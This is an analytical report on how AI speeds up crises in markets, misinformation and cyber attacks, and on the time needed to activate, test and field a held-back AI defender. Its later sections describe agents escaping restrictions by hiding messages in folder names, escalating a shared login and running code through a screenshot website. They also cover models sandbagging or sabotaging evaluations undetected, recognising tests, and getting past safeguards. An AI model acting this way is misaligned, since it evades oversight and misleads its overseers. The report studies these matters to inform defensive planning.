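Deposit runs have no automatic halt. Regulators were lucky that Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday, because they had a weekend to design a guarantee while most banks were shut. A government can order a longer closure, as Franklin Roosevelt did in March 1933 when he shut every American bank for a week. Such a closure is much more painful than a trading halt because companies can't pay wages while it lasts. A run driven by software might continue through the weekend, especially where customers can move money then.

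### Will AI make financial crises faster?

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, expects AI to compress a financial crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours. According to his slides, software reacts to news within milliseconds or seconds, firms withdraw money and cut their risks over minutes or hours, demands for extra collateral follow over hours or days, and the official response takes days or weeks.

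The argument starts from the choice to sell or stay, which every financial firm faces when prices drop sharply. Staying is better if the shock will pass, but if it won't, the first to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt. When the investment fund Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold first and lost little, while Credit Suisse was among the slowest and lost $5.5 billion. An AI that manages a bank's cash can make this choice much faster than a committee. If many banks use the same few models, they are likely to make the same choice at the same time. This could also calm a market, since banks that all stay would absorb the shock.

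*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024, revised 2025) presents a game-theoretic model in which such choices lead to faster and more severe crises. According to a later article from the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the same university, a crisis lasting minutes or hours would leave almost no time for policy intervention. These predictions are theoretical, and "minutes or hours" is an estimate, because nobody has yet observed a crisis in which AI agents did most of the selling. The half-second drop in 2010 does make the lower end easy to believe for trading.

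Danielsson argues that a slow official response makes a crisis more likely as well as more damaging, an effect the timing condition leaves out. If a bank's AI expects help to arrive too late, it has more reason to sell at once. A fast response can therefore be useful even if it is never used, provided that firms believe it would come. Danielsson and Uthemann favour lending facilities that central banks commit to beforehand and that start automatically, a form of hot standby in which money is held ready.

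Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues are somewhat less alarmed in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2026), a policy note based on their report for an advisory committee of the European Systemic Risk Board. They think adjusting existing rules is probably enough, at least for AI as it stood then. Banks might need to hold more cash in case depositors withdraw money faster, and circuit breakers might have to cover more markets and operate more often. They also suggest that central banks could use AI to help run emergency lending over intervals too short for people to react. Such a system would be fairly close to an autonomous defender, but it would work continuously and within one narrow task.

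Two of Danielsson's other arguments count against holding a general-purpose AI in reserve for a financial crisis. AI learns mostly from normal times and has the least data on rare extremes, when the reserve would be needed. And if the authorities use the same models as the banks, they are likely to miss the same dangers. Regular exercises would help with the lack of crisis data only as far as people can simulate a crisis that hasn't happened yet. Building the reserve on a different model from the banks' would help with the shared blind spots, though that model might be less capable.

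Regulators have so far concentrated on human oversight. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published a draft of 12 recommended practices. The non-binding draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), asks firms to match human oversight to the importance, risk and autonomy of each use of AI. Financial firms were already using agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). In August, *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) warned of a possible disorderly fall in markets and of risks from the most advanced AI. By October the FSB wanted firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval,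 according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

Approval triggers can slow both harmful and defensive actions. If a bank's agent must get approval before dumping a large position, the bank sells more slowly, which gives everyone else more time. The same rule would slow a defending agent trying to freeze a suspicious payment. Since a frozen payment is usually easy to release and a fire sale is hard to reverse, sensible triggers would probably treat the two differently.

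### A false report in the first hour

Markets also react to what people believe, and creating a false belief can take very little effort. Danielsson recalls a hoax of 1814, when a man in uniform arrived at an inn in Dover and claimed that Napoleon was dead. London share prices rose until the story proved false. On 22 May 2023, Twitter accounts with paid verification marks, including one posing as part of the news agency Bloomberg, spread an apparently AI-generated image of smoke rising near the Pentagon. CNN reported that the Dow fell about 80 points (roughly a quarter of one percent) between 10:06 and 10:10 a.m. and had recovered by 10:13. The local fire department publicly denied the explosion at around 10:27.

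The dip was over before the denial came. Traders could check that nothing had happened, partly because the Pentagon is large and many journalists work there. Ten years earlier, hackers had used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost about $136 billion in value and also recovered within minutes.

A false report that a bank is failing is more dangerous, because enough people acting on it can make it true. As Danielsson notes, the run would start before anyone could establish whether the report was genuine. Serious harm could then come in as little as a day, as fast as it did at Silicon Valley Bank. A false report about violence, or about a polling station on election day, might also do harm that a later correction couldn't undo.

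Corrections to false posts usually arrive late. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) estimated that a typical post on Twitter gets half of all its views within about 80 minutes. *Hoaxy* (Shao and colleagues, 2016) found that the sharing of fact-checks lagged behind the sharing of false claims by 10 to 20 hours. On those figures, a typical false post has reached most of its audience before the correction starts to circulate, although a false story can circulate for much longer than any one post about it. *The Spread of True and False News Online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) found that true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. People did most of this spreading, and the difference remained when the researchers removed automated accounts from the data.

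Software that is already running can shorten part of the delay by flagging a suspicious image within seconds. But the decisive fact about the Pentagon image was that the building was undamaged, which no analysis of the picture could fully establish. Someone who knew had to say so through a channel the public already trusted. A fire department could plausibly do this in five minutes if it had a duty officer authorized to post from a known account without further approval. An autonomous agent posting denials on the department's behalf would be faster still, but it could deny a real fire.

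### Persuasion over weeks and months

A campaign to change people's opinions takes much longer to work than a hoax. Recent experiments show that AI can be very persuasive when people talk to it directly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI outperformed champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

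Changing people's political views seems to be much harder covertly than openly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, a chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of it. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade. The covert effect may have been small partly because the topic seldom came up. A chatbot that raised it more often might have a larger effect, but users would be more likely to notice.

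In these results, one persuasive conversation with an AI takes minutes, but a campaign is slow because it has to get millions of people to have that conversation. A covert campaign avoids this problem but has a much weaker effect. If, over eight weeks, a compromised chatbot reached a tenth of voters and moved each of them by 1 point, the whole electorate would move by a tenth of a point. That could decide an extremely close election, but defenders would have had nearly two months to find the chatbot.

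*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of AI-controlled personas that keep the same identities over time, remember earlier exchanges and adjust their messages to the responses they get. An attacker could use such a swarm to make a fringe opinion look popular by having hundreds of personas express it as if they were independent people. The article proposes continuous monitoring for suspicious coordination and an observatory to share evidence about influence campaigns. It warns about what the technology allows but does not measure how quickly a swarm changes minds.

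Finding accounts that use AI to pose as people takes a long time. In an experiment that caused an outcry in 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts post more than 1,700 comments over four months in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The forum's moderators found out because the researchers told them. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had identified 968 accounts on X belonging to a Russian network that used AI software to invent American personas. The network's operators had begun developing the software in 2022. Platforms can delete accounts almost at once after identifying them, so in public debate nearly all of the mobilization time goes to detection.

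Fast activation matters little against a slow campaign. If detection takes four months, cutting activation from three weeks to one hour shortens the total by about 15%. Continuous detection by people with analytical tools would help much more, but only the platforms have most of the necessary data. If a government answered a swarm with its own swarm, citizens would have good reason to object to an official AI arguing with them under invented names, however quickly it was activated. An automatic filter that removed real people by mistake would also damage the debate it was meant to protect. Deleting a fake account is easy to justify if the evidence is good, and a campaign lasting months leaves enough time for a person to check that evidence.

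### The domains compared

An attacker may combine several of these methods. Danielsson describes how a state could sell into a thin market, spread a false report about one bank and disable a smaller institution before launching its main attack on an already fragile system. Each step shortens H for the next. It may also lengthen M, since the officials who would have to approve a response are already in emergency meetings about the first shock. The opening moves look like ordinary market trouble, so they may not be a usable sign of danger.

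The table below compares the domains. The times for markets and banks come from single events. Those for AI persuasion are rough estimates, because nobody has measured a large campaign from start to finish. The last column is a judgement.

| Domain | Time to serious harm | Can anyone reverse the harm? | Is there a pause? | Is an autonomous defender the right remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer networks | Minutes to days for one intrusion, probably days or weeks for a campaign | Partly, though stolen data stays stolen | Only if the owner disconnects machines | Sometimes, if it is already running or the campaign is long |
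| Share trading | Seconds to minutes | Often, because prices recover and exchanges can cancel trades | Yes, from five minutes to the rest of the day | Rarely, since halts and order limits are faster and safer |
| Cryptocurrency trading | Minutes to hours | Seldom | No common one | Possibly for one exchange, though fixed limits come first |
| Payments | Seconds to hours | Seldom, once the money has moved on | Only where a bank can hold a payment | Perhaps, for brief holds that a person then reviews |
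| Bank deposits | About a day in 2023, possibly hours with AI | Depositors can recover their money, but the bank seldom survives | Nights, weekends and emergency closures | No, because the shortage is of money and legal authority |
| A sudden falsehood | Minutes to hours | Usually in markets, seldom after violence or a vote | No | No, a fast and trusted denial works better |
| Slow persuasion | Weeks to months | Partly, and slowly | No, but there is time to act | No, continuous detection and account removal fit better |

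## How long it takes to activate, test and field a held-back system

An autonomous defender is most likely to be the right remedy on computer networks, so its mobilization time matters most there. Nobody has published a measurement of how long it takes to deploy one from storage. The closest evidence comes from 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI finished models with strong hacking abilities, held them back and then released them in stages.

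The comparison is loose. Both companies worried a great deal about customers misusing their models, which is less of a problem for the owner of a private reserve. Neither was trying to stop an attack in progress, and an owner in an emergency would presumably move faster. But giving a model authority to change other people's networks unsupervised, which neither company did, would call for more caution than an ordinary release.

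### Turning a model back on

In June 2026 Anthropic had to switch off a finished model and then switch it on again, which shows how much of the delay is technical. On 9 June it had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. New York time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison's script, which greeted Fable about once a minute, got its first error at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the order (*13th June 2026*, 2026).

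Turning the models back on took 19 days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had acted on a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same, but it still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Government researchers tested the filter. On 26 June the government let a group of US organizations have Mythos 5 back. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day.

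So the technical part of the return took about a day, and negotiation, the new filter and testing took the other 18. The technical work could perhaps be done in less than a day, since Anthropic had no pressing reason to hurry. On the other hand, the company presumably still had the hardware and staff in place. It also restored only its own services at first, so customers who used Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer.

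An owner starting from cold storage has to load the model onto suitable hardware, which is mostly a matter of copying. If the model's parameters fill one terabyte (an assumed size), a connection of 10 gigabits per second moves them in about 13 minutes, and one a tenth as fast needs a little over two hours. Finding the hardware could take far longer. Generous and colleagues blame a lack of computing infrastructure and slow procurement for keeping the strongest models out of much American defence work, though they don't say how long a purchase takes. The owner should also set aside computing power for monitoring the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models takes roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored.

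### Permissions and data

A running model can do little until somebody gives it permission to read and change data or systems. Permission to read is much easier to give than permission to make changes, especially if the material is already public. In spring 2026 the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and a government department, ran weekly sessions in which civil servants used frontier models to search the government's published code for weaknesses. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the centre's June account, covers a month of work across nine organizations, which produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees. Teams could start quickly because the code had passed a thorough review before publication, so sharing it with an AI company needed little further checking. The centre plans to extend the work to private government code, which lacks that advantage.

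AISI, which tests models for the same government, has tried something closer to a live defence. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week sprint in which AISI staff used frontier models to look for mistakes in the setup of their own cloud systems. AISI had unusual advantages, since it owned the systems and worked with these models every day. Two weeks is the length of the whole exercise, so it is only a rough upper limit on how long an expert owner would need to grant access.

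Outside organizations usually need vetting before they can use a held-back system. In April, Anthropic offered an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. It invited about 150 more organizations in June, but each had to meet its security requirements before getting access (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Claw Times describes three levels of access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5: the ordinary model, one for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helps with tasks such as simulated break-ins. An organization that first applies for the top level on the day of an attack has probably applied too late, although neither company has published how long its vetting takes.

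None of these examples involved an AI with permission to change a network without asking. In the UK exercise, a person on one team checked every line before passing a finding on. An autonomous defender would need accounts that can disable users, block traffic and restart servers, and a careful security department would want to debate each one. OpenAI's experience after the Hugging Face intrusion suggests how slow this can be. The company paused many research jobs that could run code or reach the internet, then decided one by one which could safely resume. On 18 August, four weeks after OpenAI said it was responsible, a significant number of its jobs involving the new Astra model were still on hold until they met stricter security rules.

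### Connecting the system to real networks

Software that works in a laboratory often fails on other people's computers. The best evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven teams built autonomous systems to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs. In the final, the systems ran for about 143 hours and nobody was allowed to intervene, which makes it a fair test of activating a finished defensive system and leaving it alone.

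Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed the teams' code and the competition's records and found that reliability affected the result more than clever technique did. The second-place system showed no activity after the third of seven phases, and the third-place system showed none after the fourth. Another system generated over 1,200 demonstrations of a single flaw, ran out of resources and crashed. Yet another found many flaws but scored poorly on repairs because the part that submitted them had a bug. Some programs had an unusual setup that stopped the systems from starting properly, and one was so large that it filled their disks.

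These teams had practised in three unscored rounds held under the same conditions as the final, and both they and the organizers fixed problems that would otherwise have caused failures. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a system that applied only basic techniques without breaking down would have finished in the top three. This is a concern for a standby defender, because a company's network is less uniform than a competition, and if the system stops working on the second day of an attack, people must defend a network they had expected it to handle.

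Connecting the reserve system takes almost no time if its owner has prepared in advance. Security companies already have software on millions of customers' machines and can send it new instructions within minutes. The reserve's owner could use the same kind of channel if the agent's software were already installed on each machine and kept up to date.

### Testing before release

Developers of the strongest models spend weeks testing them, and much of that time goes on fixing the problems the tests reveal. The clearest case is GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy. It paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter rules and began further tests of its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path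 to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, and the company released the model two days later. The process took 27 days from the first warning to release, at a company with its own testers, plenty of computing power and a strong commercial reason to be quick.

Anthropic's preparations for Fable 5 were on a similar scale. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards against hacking. The company, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards. Even so, three days after release, the government ordered a suspension over a technique that Anthropic had not blocked.

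The longer period that people sometimes quote, 60 to 90 days, comes from a proposal about training new models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that developers wait perhaps that long before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. He was not measuring how long a test takes, so the figure should not be used to estimate mobilization time.

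Checking an agent's work also takes time. Zhang and colleagues gave the competition's flaws to two simple repair agents and had two people independently review every fix that passed the automatic checks, which took two person-weeks. The reviewers found that 38% of one agent's fixes and 46% of the other's had passed every automatic check but were still wrong. Some hid the symptom and left the flaw in place. One fix made part of a program unreachable, and another caused a memory leak.

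### Releasing in stages

After testing, a careful owner gives the system to a few users, watches what happens and then adds more. The table lists the dates of the 2026 releases.

| Model | Start of the clock | First group | Wider group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April, announcement | Same day, about 50 partners | 2 June (56 days), invitations to about 150 more organizations |
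| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June, government order | 26 June (14 days), Mythos 5 for selected US organizations | 1 July (19 days), Fable 5 for everyone |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August, warning of Critical ability | 3 September (27 days), selected organizations | Paying users "in the coming days" |

Anthropic took eight weeks to go from the first group of Glasswing partners to the second. It is hard to judge how much of that time was necessary. On 2 June the company wrote that it had yet to develop safeguards strong enough for a general release of such abilities, and a week later it released Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever used. Either it finished the safeguards quickly or the earlier statement was very cautious. Either way, the timing reflects a judgement about acceptable risk, and an owner under attack might judge that risk differently.

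OpenAI split Astra's release by ability and by user, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports the order in which customers got it. The public version could review code for weaknesses but would not write attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the full abilities first. The group included the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*. Everyone else had to wait for a later expansion. OpenAI conceded that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Hugging Face had already run into refusals of that kind in July.

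This is a sensible way to introduce a dangerous product, but it can leave most defenders waiting weeks for a capability that is already finished. It also suggests that the abilities they most need in an emergency may be the last they get.

### Installing fixes and isolating machines

If the standby capability's job is to find weaknesses and write repairs, nothing is safer until the owner of each machine installs them.

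Teams in the AI Cyber Challenge final submitted repairs in an average of 45 minutes, at a cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Of the 63 flaws the organizers planted, the teams' systems found 54 and repaired 43. Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025* compares this speed with ordinary practice, in which companies take a median of 35 days to fix critical web application flaws and attackers need about 5 days on average to exploit one.

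Outside the competition, Project Glasswing found serious flaws faster than maintainers repaired them. By 22 May, after about six weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand. Anthropic itself had searched over 1,000 open-source projects and reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counts 75 of those as repaired. The true number was probably somewhat higher, because maintainers don't always announce a repair. Most of the flaws were also still within the 90 days that the industry normally allows before a flaw becomes public. But Anthropic also says that some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked it to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to repair, roughly 450 times as long as a submission took in the competition.

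Most of the difference is human work. Somebody has to reproduce the flaw, check that it matters, design a repair that breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. Specialists who reviewed 1,752 of the model's serious findings confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws, though only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. The UK exercise had the same bottleneck because its agents produced candidates far faster than people could check them. Owners who control their own code repair flaws faster, mostly because they don't have to wait for anyone else. In three weeks, businesses used a product based on a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to repair over 2,100 flaws.

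Isolating a machine is much quicker than repairing it. Disconnecting a server needs no new code, only a command and the authority to give it, and the owner can reconnect it afterwards. Isolation is therefore the realistic first job for a standby defender that arrives during an attack, and repairs can follow over the next few weeks. However, isolation also disrupts normal work. A hospital that disconnects its patient records to stop an intruder also shuts down many of its own services.

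### The danger of skipping tests

Testing and staged release take weeks, and they are the steps an anxious owner will most want to cut. The system can run without them, but not without loading the model and granting it access. The most expensive demonstration of the risk of skipping them involved a security company's system that was not an AI agent.

CrowdStrike sends two kinds of update to the protective software on its customers' machines. It tests new versions of the software automatically and manually, then releases them to its own staff, then to early adopters, and finally to everyone. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike sends out small files describing new attack techniques more quickly, so that protection can keep up with attackers, and in July 2024 it did not release these files in stages.

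At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a file of the second kind that made Windows crash. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27. By then about 8.5 million machines had gone down, according to Microsoft's count in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, seriously disrupting hospitals and airlines. Withdrawing the file did not fix the machines that had already loaded it. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis — Channel File 291* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by the evening of 29 July, ten days after the faulty release.

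A staged release would have added little delay here. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those machines first and had needed the same 78 minutes to notice and withdraw it, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since promised to release such files in stages.

The repair carried by Welchia, the counter-worm released against Blaster in 2003, more or less worked, but the worm's traffic flooded the networks it was meant to help. Internet News' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* quotes a security expert who said that it was stopping administrators from cleaning up after Blaster, and that it could cripple a large company's network even where the patch was already in place. The worm also got into the US State Department. ESJ's *State Department Blames Welchia Virus for Shutdown* (2003) reports that for a time nobody in the world could get an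 American visa, but Internet News' *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* reports only that the system was down for a few hours.

A test on a handful of machines could easily have missed this, because each copy did what its author intended and the harm came from thousands of copies searching at once. The same could happen with a fleet of defending agents. If ten thousand agents scanned their neighbours for signs of an intruder, their traffic could look very much like an attack, even though one agent doing so is harmless.

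Welchia's author probably tested the worm too little, but the Navy's delay in sending out the patch also did damage. After the worm had disrupted the Navy's network, an official admitted to Route Fifty that it would have been nice to have sent out the patch two days earlier (*Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl*, 2003).

A rough rule captures the choice. Let t be the hours that a test takes and c the damage the attack does per hour. Let p be the probability that the untested system has a serious fault that the test would catch, and D the damage that this fault would do. Skipping the test makes sense only if

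c·t > p·D

Suppose a network has 10,000 machines, testing the standby system takes 24 hours, and the untested system has a 5% chance of a fault that would bring down the whole network. Skipping the test would then lose an average of 500 machines. If the attack is taking 50 machines an hour, it will take 1,200 during the test, so the owner should skip the test. If it is taking 10 an hour, it will take 240, so the owner should run the test. This comparison counts a crashed machine as equal to a stolen one, which overstates the harm of skipping the test, since crashed machines can usually be restored.

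The test was meant mainly to estimate p, so an owner who has never exercised the reserve doesn't know whether p is 1% or 30%. At 30%, the expected loss in this example is 3,000 machines. D also grows with coverage, because a fault in the defence can do harm on every machine that runs it at once, and the worm simulations showed that stopping an epidemic requires a defence on a very large share of machines.

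An emergency also leaves time for short tests aimed at the most likely faults, and these seem to remove a good deal of risk. In the AI Cyber Challenge, all of one team's repairs proved correct on review, compared with 23% of the least accurate team's. The accurate team ran each repaired program against a stream of unusual inputs for five minutes before submitting it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this team also repaired an easier mix of flaws, so the testing may not fully explain its accuracy.

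### Why old tests lose their value

Testing in quiet times may not resolve the dilemma, because the result may not apply to what the owner fields when the attack comes. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company stress-tested the general format of the faulty file on 5 March, and that files in that format worked without trouble in March and April. When the company prepared the faulty file in July, it relied on that record and on an automatic checker, which had a bug and passed the file. The March test was sound for what it covered, but it was four and a half months old and had examined different content.

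A standby defender faces the same problem on a larger scale, because a network changes every week. Staff join and leave, departments buy new software, and a server that nobody needed last year may now run the payroll. In the UK exercise, an agent lowered its rating of one weakness after it found a backup mechanism in place. That reasoning was sound, but it would no longer hold if somebody removed the backup. A defender with a year-old picture of the network could make many such mistakes within its first minutes.

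Attackers also change. AISI warned in April 2026 that test networks without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish the best models, and by November models could take over Zero Energy, the hardened network AISI built next. If a reserve beat the best attacking agent available in April, that is very weak evidence of how it would do against GPT-6.2 Astra.

A fixed set of test questions becomes less reliable over time because models may see the answers in training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI feared that the model had already seen some of the answers, so it built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that became public between June and August. An owner who wants to know whether a reserve still works needs to test it regularly and with new questions.

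### Models that know they are being tested

Every result so far assumes that the system behaves the same way in a test as in real use. That assumption is safe for a worm or an update file but less safe for an AI agent, which may notice signs of a test, such as invented company names or a suspiciously tidy network, and act differently because of them.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that when researchers told the model to underperform on an evaluation, it did so without its monitors noticing. When instructed to, it could also sometimes commit sabotage undetected. However, OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules without being told to. These experiments show that a model can distort a test undetected, but not that any model has done so to get itself released.

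The distortion could make a reserve model look either less capable or safer than it is. A model that hides its ability would lead the owner to expect too little and perhaps leave it in storage. A model that behaves well only when observed is more dangerous. In one of OpenAI's tests, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets planted as bait in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did. Better training is the most likely explanation, and other tests support it. But a model that recognized the bait would also have scored zero, so the score alone can't show which explanation is right.

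Frequent exercises help keep test results up to date, but they are less helpful for predicting how an agent will behave in a real attack. An agent that has only run in drills has good reason to believe a real attack is another drill, and nobody knows how it would act on that belief. Owners can make tests more realistic, or examine a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour, but both take more time, and owners have little to spare.

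### A best case and a typical case

The table below adds up the time two hypothetical owners would need to activate, test and field a held-back system. The figures are based on documented times where those exist, and the rest are assumptions.

In the best case, a company keeps its own agent on warm standby to defend its network. The company has reserved the hardware and keeps the agent's software on every machine, with accounts that an administrator only has to enable. It ran a full test within the last week, and somebody with authority is awake. The agent's only task is to isolate infected machines.

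In the typical case, the system has been in cold standby for a year. Several departments and an outside supplier have to agree on what it may access or change. Its task is to find the weaknesses the attacker is using and get them repaired.

| Step | Best case | Typical case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, confirmation and decision | 1 hour | 2 days | OpenAI's targets of 30 minutes to raise an alert and 30 to clear it; roughly Hugging Face's response in July |
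| Computing power and loading | 15 minutes | 1 day | Copying one terabyte; Fable 5's return after approval |
| Permissions and data | 15 minutes | 5 days | Assumptions |
| Connection to the network | Already in place | 2 days | Assumption |
| Testing | 1 hour | 14 days | Assumption, a short repeat of last week's test; half of OpenAI's time with Astra |
| Staged rollout | 1.5 hours | 7 days | A trial group watched for as long as CrowdStrike needed to withdraw its file; an eighth of Glasswing's eight weeks |
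| Last step | 1 hour, isolating machines | 14 days, installing repairs | Assumption; Glasswing's average for serious flaws |
| **Total** | **5 hours** | **45 days** | |

The typical figure of 45 days could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The gap between the columns is more reliable, and very little of it comes from the technology. Loading the model takes one of the 45 days, testing and staged rollout take 21, and installing repairs takes 14. If isolating machines is enough, the typical owner needs about 31 days, or about 10 if they also skip the tests and the staged rollout.

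In the best case, a reserve that takes effect in five hours is only just fast enough for the attack times measured so far. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes, so the reserve would have taken effect 18 minutes before the end, and only if somebody had noticed the agent's first move. The median run took 15.4 hours, which would have left about ten hours to spare.

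The typical reserve is useless against a single intrusion of that kind. Against a campaign, its value depends on how many agents the attacker can run. In the earlier example of 1,000 target networks, an attacker with 10 agents would have taken about 480 after 31 days, so a reserve that began isolating machines then could still save about half. An attacker with 100 agents would have taken all 1,000 more than three weeks before the reserve took effect.

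## Shortening mobilization and slowing the attack

An owner who can't get earlier warning can still shorten mobilization or slow the attack. In the typical case above, loading the agent, granting it permissions, connecting it and testing it take 22 of the 31 days before it can start isolating machines. The owner could do all of this before an attack, but only by keeping the system closer to operation.

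### Cold, warm and hot standby

The levels of readiness differ in how much of that work the owner does beforehand. The table's entries are judgements, since nobody seems to have published the cost of keeping an AI defender at each level.

| Level | What it removes from mobilization | Main cost | Risk it brings back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Only the building of the system | Guarding the stored model | Nobody knows whether it still works |
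| Warm | Most of the testing, loading and paperwork | Hardware on call, staff time, regular exercises | Mistakes during exercises, and accounts that an intruder could steal |
| Hot | Also the loading, and the search for current data | Continuous computing and monitoring | Hostile text in what it reads, bad advice, escape from its restrictions |

Moving from cold to warm removes most of those 22 days, far more than moving from warm to hot would save. The five-hour best case assumed a warm system. A hot one could skip nearly all of the hour and a half spent on loading, permissions and a repeat test, and take effect in about three and a half hours.

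The extra hour and a half would raise the margin against GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy from 18 minutes to almost two hours. Even a warm system has plenty of time against the median run.

Hot standby is also expensive. A warm system exercised for four hours a week would run for 208 hours a year, while a hot system runs for all 8,760, about 42 times as long. A warm system also needs hardware on call, but that hardware can do other work in the meantime, as long as the owner can stop the work at once. Hot standby probably makes sense only on the few networks where an hour or two could decide the outcome.

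### A system that sees everything but cannot act

An agent in hot standby might read every log, alert and email in a company all day without permission to change anything. People disagree about whether such a system still counts as held back.

The argument for yes is that the dangers the owner wanted to avoid come from what an agent does, and this one can do almost nothing. Bengio and colleagues treat the range of actions open to a system as part of what makes it an agent, and the owner has left this system very few. *Option control* argues similarly that even a far more capable AI's motives don't matter for preventing a takeover if none of its options has a real chance of leading to one.

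The case for saying no is that the owner has deployed the system and only put people between it and the controls. If staff approve its recommendations without checking them, the system is in effect making the decisions. It reads text written by outsiders, so an attacker can try to mislead it at any time, and anyone who steals its access can read whatever it reads. A rival who learns that changing one setting would put the system into full operation also has little reason to consider it idle.

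The July escape shows how hard it is to take away an agent's power to act. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login for fetching software packages, and they could use it to leave each other notes without exploiting any flaw. In late June they exploited a flaw that gave the login administrator rights. After OpenAI rebuilt the server, agents wrote their messages in the names of folders. Some also used their permission to view web pages to run code on another computer, through a public website that takes screenshots of other pages. They put a small program in a very long web address, the website's browser ran it, and they read the results from the screenshot.

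Whether the system is really held back therefore depends on details that its owner can check. The owner can feed it data over a one-way link and let it answer only on a screen. The owner can also occasionally insert wrong recommendations and count how often staff approve them. If staff approve most of them, it would be safer to treat the system as one that already acts on its own. *Option control* notes that people who discuss superintelligence often assume nobody could restrict it tightly enough. A company's defender would be much less capable than a superintelligence, but the agents that escaped in July were too.

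### Tests, drills and partial activation

How well warm standby works depends on earlier preparation. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff may use it internally, and describes how new models are checked against jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that testers found in earlier rounds. The owner of a reserve could likewise lock any version that hasn't passed such an evaluation and repeat every attack that once fooled the agent. The lock needs an emergency procedure, though, because a lapsed test could otherwise make the reserve unusable on the day of an attack.

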